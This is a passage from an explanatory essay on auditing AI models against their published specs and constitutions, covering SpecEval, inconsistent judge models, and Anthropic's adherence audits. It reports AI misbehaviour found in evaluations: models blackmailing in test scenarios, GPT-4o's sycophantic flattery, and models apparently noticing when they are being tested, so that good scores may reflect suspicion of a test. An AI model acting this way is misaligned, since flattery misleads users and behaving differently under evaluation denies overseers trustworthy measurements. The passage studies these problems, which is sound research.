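The correlations are not directly comparable because the audits tested very different things. Liking a particular charity is close to trying to pay it, whereas predicting how often it gives in to pressure requires a model to have information about its own past behavior. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn from text how AI assistants generally behave, and that training does not reward them for tracking their own tendencies.

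This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that models with better answers about the constitution blackmailed less. Anthropic compared models that had received more or less teaching, while Blandfort and Pawar compared one model's predictions across situations. More teaching probably improves both a model's answers and its behavior, but it doesn't follow that the model can predict in which situations it will misbehave. A developer can therefore use open questions to compare two sets of documents, but should not take a model's "I would not lie" as evidence that it won't.

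Questionnaires are an especially poor guide to the values of agents. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) presented the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and the four models it compared showed very different values in the two formats. Most documents about a value describe an assistant in conversation, so a developer might expect the value not to carry over to agent tasks.

### Marking answers against a published spec

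*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited models against developers' own documents. The researchers took 118 statements from documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test questions for each. AI judges then marked whether answers from 16 models followed the statements. When each company's model judged its own company's answers against its own company's document, Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, where 1 means every answer complied.

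These figures are weak evidence about the effects of training on documents. The newest Claude model in the audit was 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic first used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on a released model with Opus 4.5. The audit measured Claude against the 2023 constitution and Google's models against a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022.

One statement from OpenAI's spec shows how much a score can depend on wording. It asks the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Most models scored badly on it. In one case, the judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's wording and the judges' narrow reading, so the models may have understood "prevent harm" better than the judges did.

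Judge models also change their verdicts depending on how many rules they are given. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that told a user to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks and didn't suggest consulting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke OpenAI's rule on regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the whole spec. The inconsistency was almost always in this lenient direction, and it grew with the number of rules in every model tested. Further training of the judge and clearer rules helped, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. The same answers could therefore look better when audited against a full constitution than against one rule at a time.

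Anthropic audits its own models against its constitution. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a third-party summary of the method, an AI investigator works from 40 areas where the constitution recommends something different from what any well-behaved assistant would do by default. It sets up situations that force a choice between the two, and each transcript gets a score from −3 to +3. This design is sensible because a model gets no credit for ordinary good behavior. However, the audit does not distinguish honesty from the wish to seem honest unless some of the situations make the two conflict.

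In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on this measure. In May it had written that Claude Opus 4.8 adhered well to its constitution, but noted "concerning hints" that the model could tell when it was under evaluation. In June it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. These earlier findings are a reason for caution, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test would score as high as one that holds the values.

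### Why a failure does not reveal a misread word

Suppose a developer publishes a spec that requires honesty, and its released assistant tells a user that a fatally flawed business plan is excellent. One explanation is that training taught the assistant to apply the word "honest" to whatever users welcome, but several others would also account for the answer.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
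|---|---|
| "Honest" selects what users welcome | The model also calls other people's welcome falsehoods honest |
| The binding is right, but later rewards outweighed the value | Copies from before reinforcement learning point out the flaw |
| The model treats honesty as a trait of a character called Claude or Gemini | The answer changes with the assistant's name |
| The spec also asks for encouragement and doesn't say which rule wins | Models trained on similar principles disagree about the case |
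| The model failed to notice the flaw | It also misses the flaw when the plan belongs to nobody in particular |
| The judge was wrong, and the plan is good | Experts who read the plan disagree with the judge |

In at least one case, a developer has blamed rewards for a model's departure from its written values. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the company's spec. Ahmed and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted different feedback signals. OpenAI had not changed the meaning of any word in the spec, and the change can be explained without a theory of binding.

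Gaps in specs are another common cause of bad answers. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 70,000 of their 300,000 test questions split the models sharply, with some favouring a value and others opposing it. Violations of the spec were 5 to 13 times as common on the questions that divided the models most. The researchers argue that models trained on similar principles should not diverge like this unless the principles are ambiguous or contradictory. A model may understand every word of its spec and still answer such a question badly because no instruction settles it.

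Outsiders can run some of the checks in the table, such as changing the assistant's name or asking whether a third person's flattery was honest, but they can't examine copies of the model from earlier in training. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence from a model's behaviour from evidence about the process that produced it, and finds significant gaps in both. It adds that some violations are hard to notice, since a user may not realise that a model has manipulated her.

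In a conversation on Lawfare, Amanda Askell of Anthropic said that without a published constitution, people can't tell whether a model's developer intended its bad behaviour or made a mistake in training. With the document, they can see that it was a mistake, but not which part of the training went wrong.

Successes are just as hard to attribute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero because Anthropic had trained it on situations closely resembling the test, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same tests, but Anthropic had changed its documents, example chats, reinforcement learning environments and rewards, so only the experiments on smaller copies show the effect of the documents alone. In later work beyond the blackmail tests, researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog ran models through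 many simulated deployments, read the transcripts by hand and still found concerning behaviour.
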